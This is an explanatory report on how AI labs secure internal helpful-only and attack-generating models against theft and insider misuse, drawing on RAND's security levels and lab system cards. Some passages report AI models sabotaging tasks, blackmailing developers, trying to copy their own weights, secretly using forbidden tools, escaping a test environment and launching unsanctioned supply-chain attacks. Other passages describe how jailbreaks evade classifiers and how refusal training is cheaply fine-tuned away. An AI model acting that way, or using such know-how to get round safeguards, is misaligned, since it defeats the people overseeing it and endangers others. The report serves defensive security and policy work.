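# Securing internal attack-generation models against leakage and insider misuse

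## What internal attack-generation models are and why labs build them

Companies that develop large language models also keep versions that refuse few or no requests, and they set up some of these to produce attacks, such as prompts that get past another model's safeguards or code that exploits a software flaw. Developers use these versions to measure danger, because they have to test a new model on tasks like making a weapon or breaking into a network to find out how much it could help someone do them. They also use them for defence, because they train the filters around public chatbots on examples of attacks, which a model that does not refuse can write in bulk.

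The same models would be useful to criminals and hostile intelligence services, who would otherwise have to defeat the public version's protections. Outsiders may therefore try to steal them. Insiders, meaning people with authorised access such as employees and contractors, may misuse them or expose them by mistake. A "safeguard-reduced model" is any internal model or configuration that its developer runs with some or all of the refusals, filters or monitoring removed. The narrower term "attack generator" means a model trained or set up to produce attacks. Much of the public information about both comes from two American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT).

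### Weights and the safeguards around them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the specialised chips to run them can use the model without the developer's controls. Customers of most commercial models have only query access, which means they send prompts to the developer's servers and read the answers. Weight access, the ability to read or copy the files that contain the weights, normally stays inside the company. The gpt-oss models are an exception because OpenAI published their weights for anyone to download.

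After the first and longest phase of training, developers train the model further to behave as an assistant and decline dangerous requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so every copy of the model keeps the refusals, but it does not delete what the model learned earlier. OpenAI also tried removing some dangerous material before training gpt-oss, by filtering the text and roughly halving several biology datasets, but the effect was small. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. They found gpt-oss no weaker at biology than its general ability would predict.

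The other production safeguards are outside the model's weights. The most elaborate are classifiers, separate models that score each conversation for forbidden content and can stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example conversations of each kind, and the researchers use these to train two classifiers. One scores the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as it appears, one word fragment at a time, and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

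Attackers found ways to disguise an answer so that it looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counters this with a classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt. To save computing power, a simpler detector first screens each exchange using values the main model has already computed while producing its reply, and only the exchanges it flags go to the classifier. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the older system.

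A flag does not always lead to a refusal. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, queries on some risky topics went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The other two layers are a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts, and offline monitoring, which reviews conversations afterwards. Offline monitoring happens too late to block an answer, but it can spend more computing time on each conversation. Under exemptions described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), vetted customers can have certain classifier blocks switched off for legitimate scientific work.

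Among these layers, classifiers, system prompts and monitoring belong to the system that serves the model, so the developer can leave them out without changing the weights. Without them, the model still has its refusal training and refuses many plainly malicious requests, but it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without classifiers.

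A model without refusal training needs different weights from one that has it. A developer can keep a snapshot that never had the training, or train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues trained them away in gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts dropped to nearly 0%, and its score on a test of graduate-level science held up. A lab can still run classifiers around such a model, but if it removes those too, only the model's own ability limits what a user can get from it. A thief who copies the weights of a public model gets the refusal training but none of the other safeguards, and the gpt-oss result suggests that refusal training would not stop a thief with the skill to retrain the model.

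### Four kinds of internal model

Helpful-only models follow instructions and are not trained to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical use. Experts in biological and chemical defence worked with a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated how much it had helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Even this snapshot occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the harmful tasks, so helpful-only training does not guarantee a helpful answer every time.

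Non-experts also use model versions with safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic as having run such a trial. Groups of eight to ten contracted participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude "with safeguards removed". The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

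A developer can also take a model that it has released, or is about to release, and run the same weights with reduced safeguards. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example. Anthropic sells both, and they are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off for its cyber tests. In one test, Anthropic gave the model crashes from an outdated version of the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. The model produced 245 in 250 attempts, though against a stripped-down copy of the browser without some of its usual defences. OpenAI likewise switches off its production classifiers when it runs ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into break-ins.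 In July 2026, models under that test got out of their test environment and into another company's systems.

Anthropic uses the phrase "without safeguards" for both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1, which can mislead readers. Mythos 5.1 lacks the blocking classifiers but keeps its refusal training, and it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A security rule that covers one of these configurations may miss the other.

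Worst-case models go further than either, because their developer deliberately trains them to be as dangerous as possible. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable adversary could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with a strong technical team and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser and another on hacking competitions. Overall, these versions were less capable than o3, an OpenAI model already rated below the company's "High" danger threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached that threshold. OpenAI released the original model and withheld the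 dangerous versions. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method, reasoning that it would give adversaries little help.

Labs use attack generators for automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another so that the developer can find and fix weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it for new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. They then added these attacks to the training data for their classifiers. Anthropic has continued the practice, training the cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 partly on attacks from what its system card calls "internal automated red teamers". It also takes jailbreaks found in the wild, has a model write large numbers of variants, and trains a classifier to block them all.

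The generator that Sharma and colleagues describe was a helpful-only model given the right prompt, not a separately built system. Anyone who can query a lab's helpful-only model may therefore already have an attack generator, whether or not the lab lists one among its assets.

### Why a model that refuses cannot stand in

When a model refuses a task, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could do it. On one biology test with long written answers, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to release scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. The worst-case version, which had extra biology training, scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues point out that some of the gain came from that training, so not all of it was ability that the refusals had hidden. Still, OpenAI could have learned nothing from the zero score about what an adversary could get out of the model.

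The same problem affects newer systems. Anthropic found several of its biological tests of Mythos 5.1 "prone to refusal-based underperformance" and used scores from the helpful-only snapshot instead. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 refused to run an influence campaign, and that its helpful-only version, which did not refuse, remained well below the ability needed to run one autonomously. Only the helpful-only result shows that the risk was low because the model lacked the ability. Tests of the guarded product can be even less informative. Fable 5.1 passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so a cyber test of Fable 5.1 would mostly measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not report such a test.

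Testers can jailbreak the public version of a model, but jailbreaking tends to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. When they wrapped the questions in two jailbreaks of the sort that had beaten older classifiers, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A lab that measured danger this way would underestimate it, by an amount that depends on which jailbreak it used. An attacker who later found a jailbreak that reduced accuracy less would have a more capable model than the one the lab tested.

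Labs also need an unrestricted model as a baseline for testing safeguards. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded Claude model, with payments of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful when it earns at least half the marks that a model without safeguards earns. Labs need an unrestricted model before testing too, when they train the classifiers used as safeguards, because a model that refuses will not write the harmful examples the classifiers train on.

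Labs need such models for fewer purposes than it may seem, though. Of the four main biology tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, only one drew substantial refusals; most of the others asked harmless questions that stand in for harmful ones. Anthropic used the finished Mythos 5.1, without removing its refusals, for its automated tests on designing novel biological agents. So a lab has good reason to keep a helpful-only model for openly harmful tasks and for making training data, but much less reason to use one for everything else. Worst-case fine-tuning is most justified when a developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then fine-tune them the same way. For a closed model, it matters mainly if the developer thinks someone might steal the weights.

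### Weights, query access and outputs

A lab that keeps such models can lose the weights, the access to them, or what they have written.

A model's weights are files, so anyone who steals them has a complete copy of the model. Exfiltration is the removal of protected data from where it should stay. The measures Anthropic adopted against it in 2025 include egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, and two-party control, which requires a second person to approve any request for sensitive access. The weights of a helpful-only or worst-case model contain the dangerous behaviour, while in a released model run with its classifiers off, that behaviour depends on the configuration. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, so there is no separate Mythos file to protect, and anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, the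 less guarded product.

Query access can leak without anyone copying the model files, either because someone obtains a working login or because a person who already has one misuses it. More people tend to have query access than weight access, because people outside the company need it for their work. The contractors in the bioweapons trial had it, and Anthropic has external evaluators test model versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. The developer can revoke query access if it notices the misuse.

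Outputs are the easiest of the three to overlook. Automated red-teaming produces collections of jailbreaks, and classifier training produces harmful questions paired with harmful answers. Expert sessions produce written scenarios, and the experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 judged theirs largely feasible. Cyber tests produce exploit code. Some of it targets flaws that the software's makers have already fixed, as in the Firefox test, but another of Anthropic's tests requires the model to find and exploit a flaw in fully patched open-source software, and Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets there. All of this is text, so much smaller than a set of weights that a limit on outgoing data sized to stop the theft of a model would do little to stop it. A workable plan for a weapon keeps its value much longer than a stolen jailbreak, because Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers against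 a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, after which it should work less often against Claude.

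## Who could steal or misuse them, and what each would gain

A foreign intelligence service that copied a lab's weights would gain almost as much from the ordinary model as from a helpful-only version, because it could train the refusals away. An employee who wants help with an attack doesn't need to steal anything, and would gain a great deal from a model that doesn't refuse. So the added harm from losing a safeguard-reduced model rather than an ordinary one depends on who gets it and how.

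### Attackers and their resources

Much of the later work on this subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, 14 of them staff of leading AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scale, and the table below condenses that study's wording.

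| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
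| OC4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover from a state |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

RAND's scale puts one disgruntled researcher on the same level as a ten-person criminal gang because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The budgets in the table can also make states look more constrained than they are. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reuse the tools they build, so one more target costs them much less than those budgets imply.

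What attackers would want also depends on how capable they are. An amateur could do little with terabytes of weights without renting specialised chips and learning to run them, but could use a stolen login or a list of working jailbreaks the same day. A criminal group could run a stolen model for fraud or extortion without being monitored. A state already employs skilled hackers, but would want the model for the volume of work it can do and for clues to how the developer built it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

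RAND also groups 38 attack vectors, the techniques that attackers chain together to reach and copy weights, into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (gaining access through people). Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for states.

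All 38 attack vectors on RAND's list are ways to steal weights. RAND acknowledged that misuse of legitimate access also matters but left it out of scope, so the list does not cover an employee who asks a helpful-only model for a working exploit.

### Insiders, willing and careless

Five of the vectors rely on human intelligence. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, or train an agent to apply for a job. The attacker can also target the company, by building leverage through investments and grants or by getting its leaders to approve access.

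A recruiter can make approaching an employee less risky by lying about who is asking and why. In RAND's example, the recruiter tells an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast that the theft is part of a plan to slow it down. Extortion may start with a small favour, such as copying one file, which the recruiter then threatens to report. Placing an agent in advance takes more effort, but many employers use similar hiring criteria, so a state can prepare a candidate before choosing a target.

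Other vectors depend on employees' mistakes. Attackers use social engineering to trick employees into handing over a password or approving a login. Employees also misconfigure systems in ways that expose data, and they make extra copies of sensitive files. The security team may not know about a researcher's local copy or an old training checkpoint. RAND's examples from outside AI include a stolen laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records of 17.5 million veterans and service members. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about the human-intelligence vectors but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

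The official US definition of insider risk covers mistakes as well as malice. In 2012 the National Insider Threat Task Force defined it as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) quotes this definition and adds that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA explicitly mentions carelessness. At a lab, the definition would cover a researcher who leaves a helpful-only model open to a whole department, even if nobody deliberately misuses it.

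The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no standing or temporary access, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access, so "sophisticated" refers to access rather than skill. The policy also names state-compromised insiders, who act for a government by choice or under pressure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said its security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, though exactly whom this excludes is disputed.

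These classes suit the theft of weights better than misuse. A contractor who can prompt a helpful-only model all day, but cannot request access to the servers that hold it, counts as a basic insider, even though prompting access is enough for someone who wants help with a weapon or a break-in.

### A copied weight file

According to RAND, an attacker who stole the weights of a helpful-only model would need only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network) to run it. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. The attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The lab could not monitor the stolen copy, switch it off or get it back.

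All of this also applies to a stolen copy of the ordinary model, except that the thief would have to remove the refusals, which can be very cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Delaney and colleagues cite that work when they warn that thieves could fine-tune safety measures away. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the gpt-oss result supports the same conclusion. A helpful-only file therefore saves a competent thief a little work.

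Stealing a worst-case model would save a thief much more work than stealing an ordinary one, because the thief wouldn't have to repeat the extra training. That training took suitable data, computing power and people who know the dangerous subject well enough to judge the results. If the thief posted the file online, less skilled users could also download a model already trained in the dangerous subject. If the stolen model were an ordinary one, they would get a general model, and somebody would first have to remove its refusals.

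In an April 2026 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues write that stealing an internal model "is likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing the weights of a public one. They say this in a footnote explaining why they concentrate on insiders, and don't argue it at length. But a good reason to believe it is that a public model has to be online all the time for large numbers of customers, which RAND treats as a constraint on how far a company can isolate the weights. A lab can keep an internal model for a few dozen testers on a handful of machines with no connection to the outside.

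Labs may not do so. Internal models change quickly, through what Delaney and colleagues describe as short-lived variants and experimental alterations, and each variant leaves files that someone has to track or delete. Those are the forgotten copies that RAND warns about. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, points to another weakness. Companies tie their security to the results of dangerous-capability tests, and a variant that a small team uses for research may never go through those tests. It could then have weaker protection than the public model it came from.

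The essay proposes that companies list all their internal models, assess each one, and, if it is riskier than their leading public model, protect it well enough to stop an OC4 attacker. This goes further than the footnote but does not contradict it, since a model can deserve better protection than another even if it is no easier to steal. The footnote's claim is most plausible where a lab keeps every variant in the same hardened storage as its public models, and much less plausible where researchers keep their own copies.

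A model's being unreleased may matter more to a thief than its lack of safeguards. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, so a thief who took it in early March would have had hacking abilities that Anthropic's public models lacked. That lead would shrink as open-weight models, which anyone can download, improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and frontier models on cyber tasks in 2026, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the gap as four to seven months, down from six to ten. The institute cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If they do, a stolen model's advantage in hacking would last about half a year.

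### Misuse without theft

An employee who wants a working exploit from the public product has to get past its classifiers with a jailbreak, which may make the answers worse. With query access to a helpful-only model that runs without classifiers, the employee can just ask for the exploit. Egress limits and encrypted storage don't prevent this, because no file leaves the lab. An outsider who tricks an employee out of a login gets the same access, and if the lab's login security is poor, this takes no more than OC1 or OC2 resources.

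Delaney and colleagues suggest judging the danger by means, motive and opportunity, and comparing the internal model with what anyone can already use. A helpful-only version of a public model may contain no more knowledge than the public version, but it gives users the answers that are blocked in the public version, and those matter most to a person planning harm. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask labs to tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced safety filters.

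The clearest measure of what such a person could gain in hacking ability dates from December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks by OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's builders had modelled likely threats and reviewed the design for security, and had not deliberately planted a way in. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and let them work autonomously.

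EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute's blog post gives the median cost of a run as $168. At that price, RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur's whole operation would pay for five attempts.

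The conditions favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, whereas a real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The same result is less likely with the public product because the models' safeguards were disabled, but it is still relevant here because an insider with access to a safeguard-reduced model would also be working without those safeguards.

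Other tests suggest that this ability has limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still considered the Zero Energy result serious enough to say that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

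Misuse in place has drawbacks for the insider. The lab knows who its users are, may record what they type, and can dismiss them or have them arrested. It can also cut off their access, leaving them with only the answers they already have, whereas a thief with the weights can keep trying for years. But an insider with one harmful project in mind may need only a few sessions, so monitoring that catches misuse a month later could be too late.

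### A leaked collection of attacks

Attackers can use a stolen folder of jailbreaks or exploit code without special chips. The least capable attackers would gain more from it than from anything else a lab could lose, because someone else has already done the skilled work. A public product with working safeguards should not produce such a collection, so the risk exists only because the lab ran an attack generator and kept the results.

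The nearest published analysis concerns research know-how, which is also compact and easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that it can leak through a short conversation, a visible screen or a brief note. Their experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs, and worried about former employees and careless talk at conferences. They also warned that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show staff material they aren't permitted to see. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people have all of it.

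A collection of attacks should be easier to contain than know-how, because researchers carry know-how in their heads but don't memorise thousands of jailbreaks. A lab can keep the collection on one monitored system and train its classifiers there, so very few people need to open the files.

The damage from a leak depends on what was leaked. Jailbreaks lose value quickly, but exploit code can stay dangerous after a fix is released because many organisations are slow to install it. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide using an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. RAND gives the more recent example of a flaw in Log4J, a widely used Java component. In 2024, more than two years after the flaw was disclosed, 11 percent of Java codebases were still vulnerable. An exploit that an internal model wrote against an outdated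 browser may therefore still work on some people's computers.

A large enough collection of attacks can also serve as training data. RAND's AI-specific attack vectors include distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate an existing one by using its answers. Someone with thousands of attacks, each paired with the request that produced it, could train a freely available model to write more. How well this works depends on the ability of the model being trained, so the result would probably be weaker than the original generator.

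### A senior insider seeking power

Controls against insiders usually assume that the company's leaders can be trusted. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, drops that assumption. Anyone seizing power has so far needed many other people to cooperate, and the paper argues that AI more broadly capable than humans could remove that need in three ways. Heads of government or the military could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and use them to gather power until a coup became possible.

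Unrestricted internal models make the second and third of these easier. Human engineers and models with refusal training might decline to hide a loyalty in a successor model or to plan the blackmail of an official. A helpful-only model would probably do both, so an executive would need far fewer willing accomplices. The usual controls offer little protection, because an executive may be able to choose the second person in a two-party control or order staff to stop recording certain conversations.

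The paper recommends that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties so that no one has sole access. The last proposal conflicts with the standard advice in this field, which is to give as few people as possible access to a dangerous model. Sharing the guarded version widely would reduce the conflict, but it would not give outsiders the abilities that the safeguards block. Giving trusted outside bodies access to the logs of unrestricted models would provide a check on company leaders without adding many new users.

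There are reasons to doubt the coup scenario. It requires abilities well beyond breaking into networks, and one group would have to hold them alone for long enough to use them. Several companies now have models of similar strength, and open models lag only briefly on cyber tasks, so an exclusive lead probably would not last. Soldiers, judges and officials would also have time to resist unless AI had already replaced many of them. However, Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hold back models that speed up their own research, which would widen the gap between internal and public systems. No experiment can settle how likely a coup is. But if the head of a lab can approve their own access to an unrestricted model, the lab has no control over that person's use of it, whether for a coup or a lesser abuse.

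### The model as an insider

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the insider can be the model itself, not only a person who misuses it or takes something from it. By their definition, an insider has authorised access and causes damage, intentionally or not, so an AI agent with access to internal systems can be one. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, blackmailed their developers, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and secretly used forbidden tools. Their memo concerns models in US government agencies, and they accept that behaviour in contrived tests does not show what a model will do in normal use.

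According to the essay *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, AI companies protect themselves from customers with fixed, automatic limits, which work because customers need only a few functions. Engineers need much broader access, so colleagues review their code and approve their sensitive commands, which is practical because there are few engineers. AI agents that do engineering work would need the same access as engineers but could be as numerous as customers, so automatic limits would be too restrictive and human review too slow.

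Several readers of the essay replied that agents don't need such broad access. A company could give each agent a narrow role, make it request permission for each task, and keep the chips that run the model separate from the tools it uses. Many companies already divide access among their human staff this way. Companies could choose this narrower design, but another reader objected that commercial pressure will push them towards a single agent that does the whole job, because it is cheaper and probably works better.

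Removing a model's refusals does not give it goals of its own. A helpful-only model may do exactly what it is told, in which case the danger comes from whoever instructs it. The concern is greater in cyber testing, where the lab gives a model hacking tools, tells it to break into something and may turn off the systems that would normally stop it. A model that pursues its task too broadly can then do real damage without hostile intent. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software or services it relies on.

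## Security levels and legal duties proposed for model weights

Most published standards and laws on AI security focus on keeping copies of the weights inside the lab. They call for more protection as a model becomes more capable, but hardly any distinguish a model that refuses dangerous requests from one that doesn't.

The best-known framework is RAND's set of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which match the five categories of attacker on its OC scale. A lab at SL3, for example, should be able to stop attackers up to OC3. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams rather than as a standard that an auditor could certify.

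### RAND's five levels

RAND expects SL1 to stop only the most trivial attackers, such as amateurs. The lab encrypts the weights, gives access only to the groups of employees who need it, and logs which account opened the files and when. It can store the weights with an ordinary cloud provider. Employees get basic security training when they join, and log in with a password plus a code from a text message or an app.

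SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and a separate system protects the encryption keys. The whole development team may have access, but everyone logs in with a physical security key, and the lab records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. Researchers can still copy weights to another server for their work, so the security team has to block copies that break the rules or regularly search the network for them, which matters for short-lived internal variants. An outside firm also tests the lab's defences. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab that has reached that level.

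Insiders come in at SL3, along with crime syndicates. The lab keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that do nothing less sensitive, and researchers can no longer make their own copies. Even authorised users cannot read the files directly. They have three ways to work with them:

- an interface that the security team has reviewed, which returns only the model's answers or the values needed for training;
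- a secure environment that runs any code but lets very little data out, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year;
- a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

RAND would let at most 100 people use the second route, 50 use the third, and 20 copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy, such as one for a new data centre. Two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, and access permissions would expire unless renewed.

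SL3 is also the first level with serious vetting. The lab runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Security staff read samples of sensitive interactions, while software checks for anomalies such as a sudden rise in outgoing data. Employees know about the monitoring, which should deter some of them from misuse. An outside team receives employee credentials and simulates an attack by a malicious insider. The lab also maintains two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

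SL4 is meant to withstand standard operations by leading state groups, and at this level RAND no longer relies on software for the most important protections. The weights sit in a physically separate installation, and hardware limits the total data that leaves it, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs only approved code. Neither one person nor two people together can reach the machines without further approval. The lab delays changes to the code around the weights by at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

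People with direct access to the weights come under a reliability programme like the one the US military runs for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors. SL4 partly addresses the risk of a corrupt executive by having the company tell employees how to go outside it, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access involving a senior official.

SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The lab either keeps the weights on a completely isolated network or puts them in tamper-proof devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any route, including on paper. Nobody works with the system alone, armed guards protect it, and staff inspect the equipment roughly every week. Engineers must prove mathematically that the most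 critical hardware does what its design specifies. SL5 has eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach this level, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access. Some wanted a limit in the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. RAND's figures of 100, 50 and 20 people are therefore a compromise between opinions and have no experimental support.

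### Gaps for models without safeguards

RAND's security levels cover weights used for research and internal work as well as public products, so they apply to a helpful-only snapshot. But their limits on the number of people apply only to those who can access or copy the weights, not to employees or contractors who send prompts. A lab could let 20 people copy a helpful-only model and 1,000 people ask it for exploits without exceeding any of the three limits.

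Two SL3 measures come closer to the problem. One, the closest RAND comes to a rule for safeguard-reduced models, is that sufficiently capable models should have no separate connection that bypasses the limits and monitoring. RAND lists this among the rules for software that accesses the weights, so it may only be meant to close off other ways of copying them. However, its summary refers to "model interactions that bypass monitoring or constraints", which describes an unmonitored connection to a helpful-only model well.

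The other measure is to monitor queries and block jailbreaks and questions about dangerous content. A lab that applied this literally to a helpful-only model would block the tests it built the model for. The obvious solution is to lift the block but keep recording and reviewing the queries. RAND doesn't describe such an exception, so a lab has to decide for itself who may lift the block, for how long, and who reads the records.

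RAND also raises the possibility that labs could one day match security measures to each model's assessed risk, and protect any model that could be dangerous by default until they have assessed it. That default would be useful for the many internal variants that no one tests.

### Turning SL5 into a specification

RAND described SL5 partly in terms of equipment that nobody had built. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into something a lab could plan and buy. In *Security*, a conference talk that May, co-lead Thiergart (2025) described it as a group of about 40 people who wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. The other co-lead heads the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group intends to produce a technical roadmap and a standard.

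The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026, by which time 100 people were working on the technical side. It is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting systems. The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

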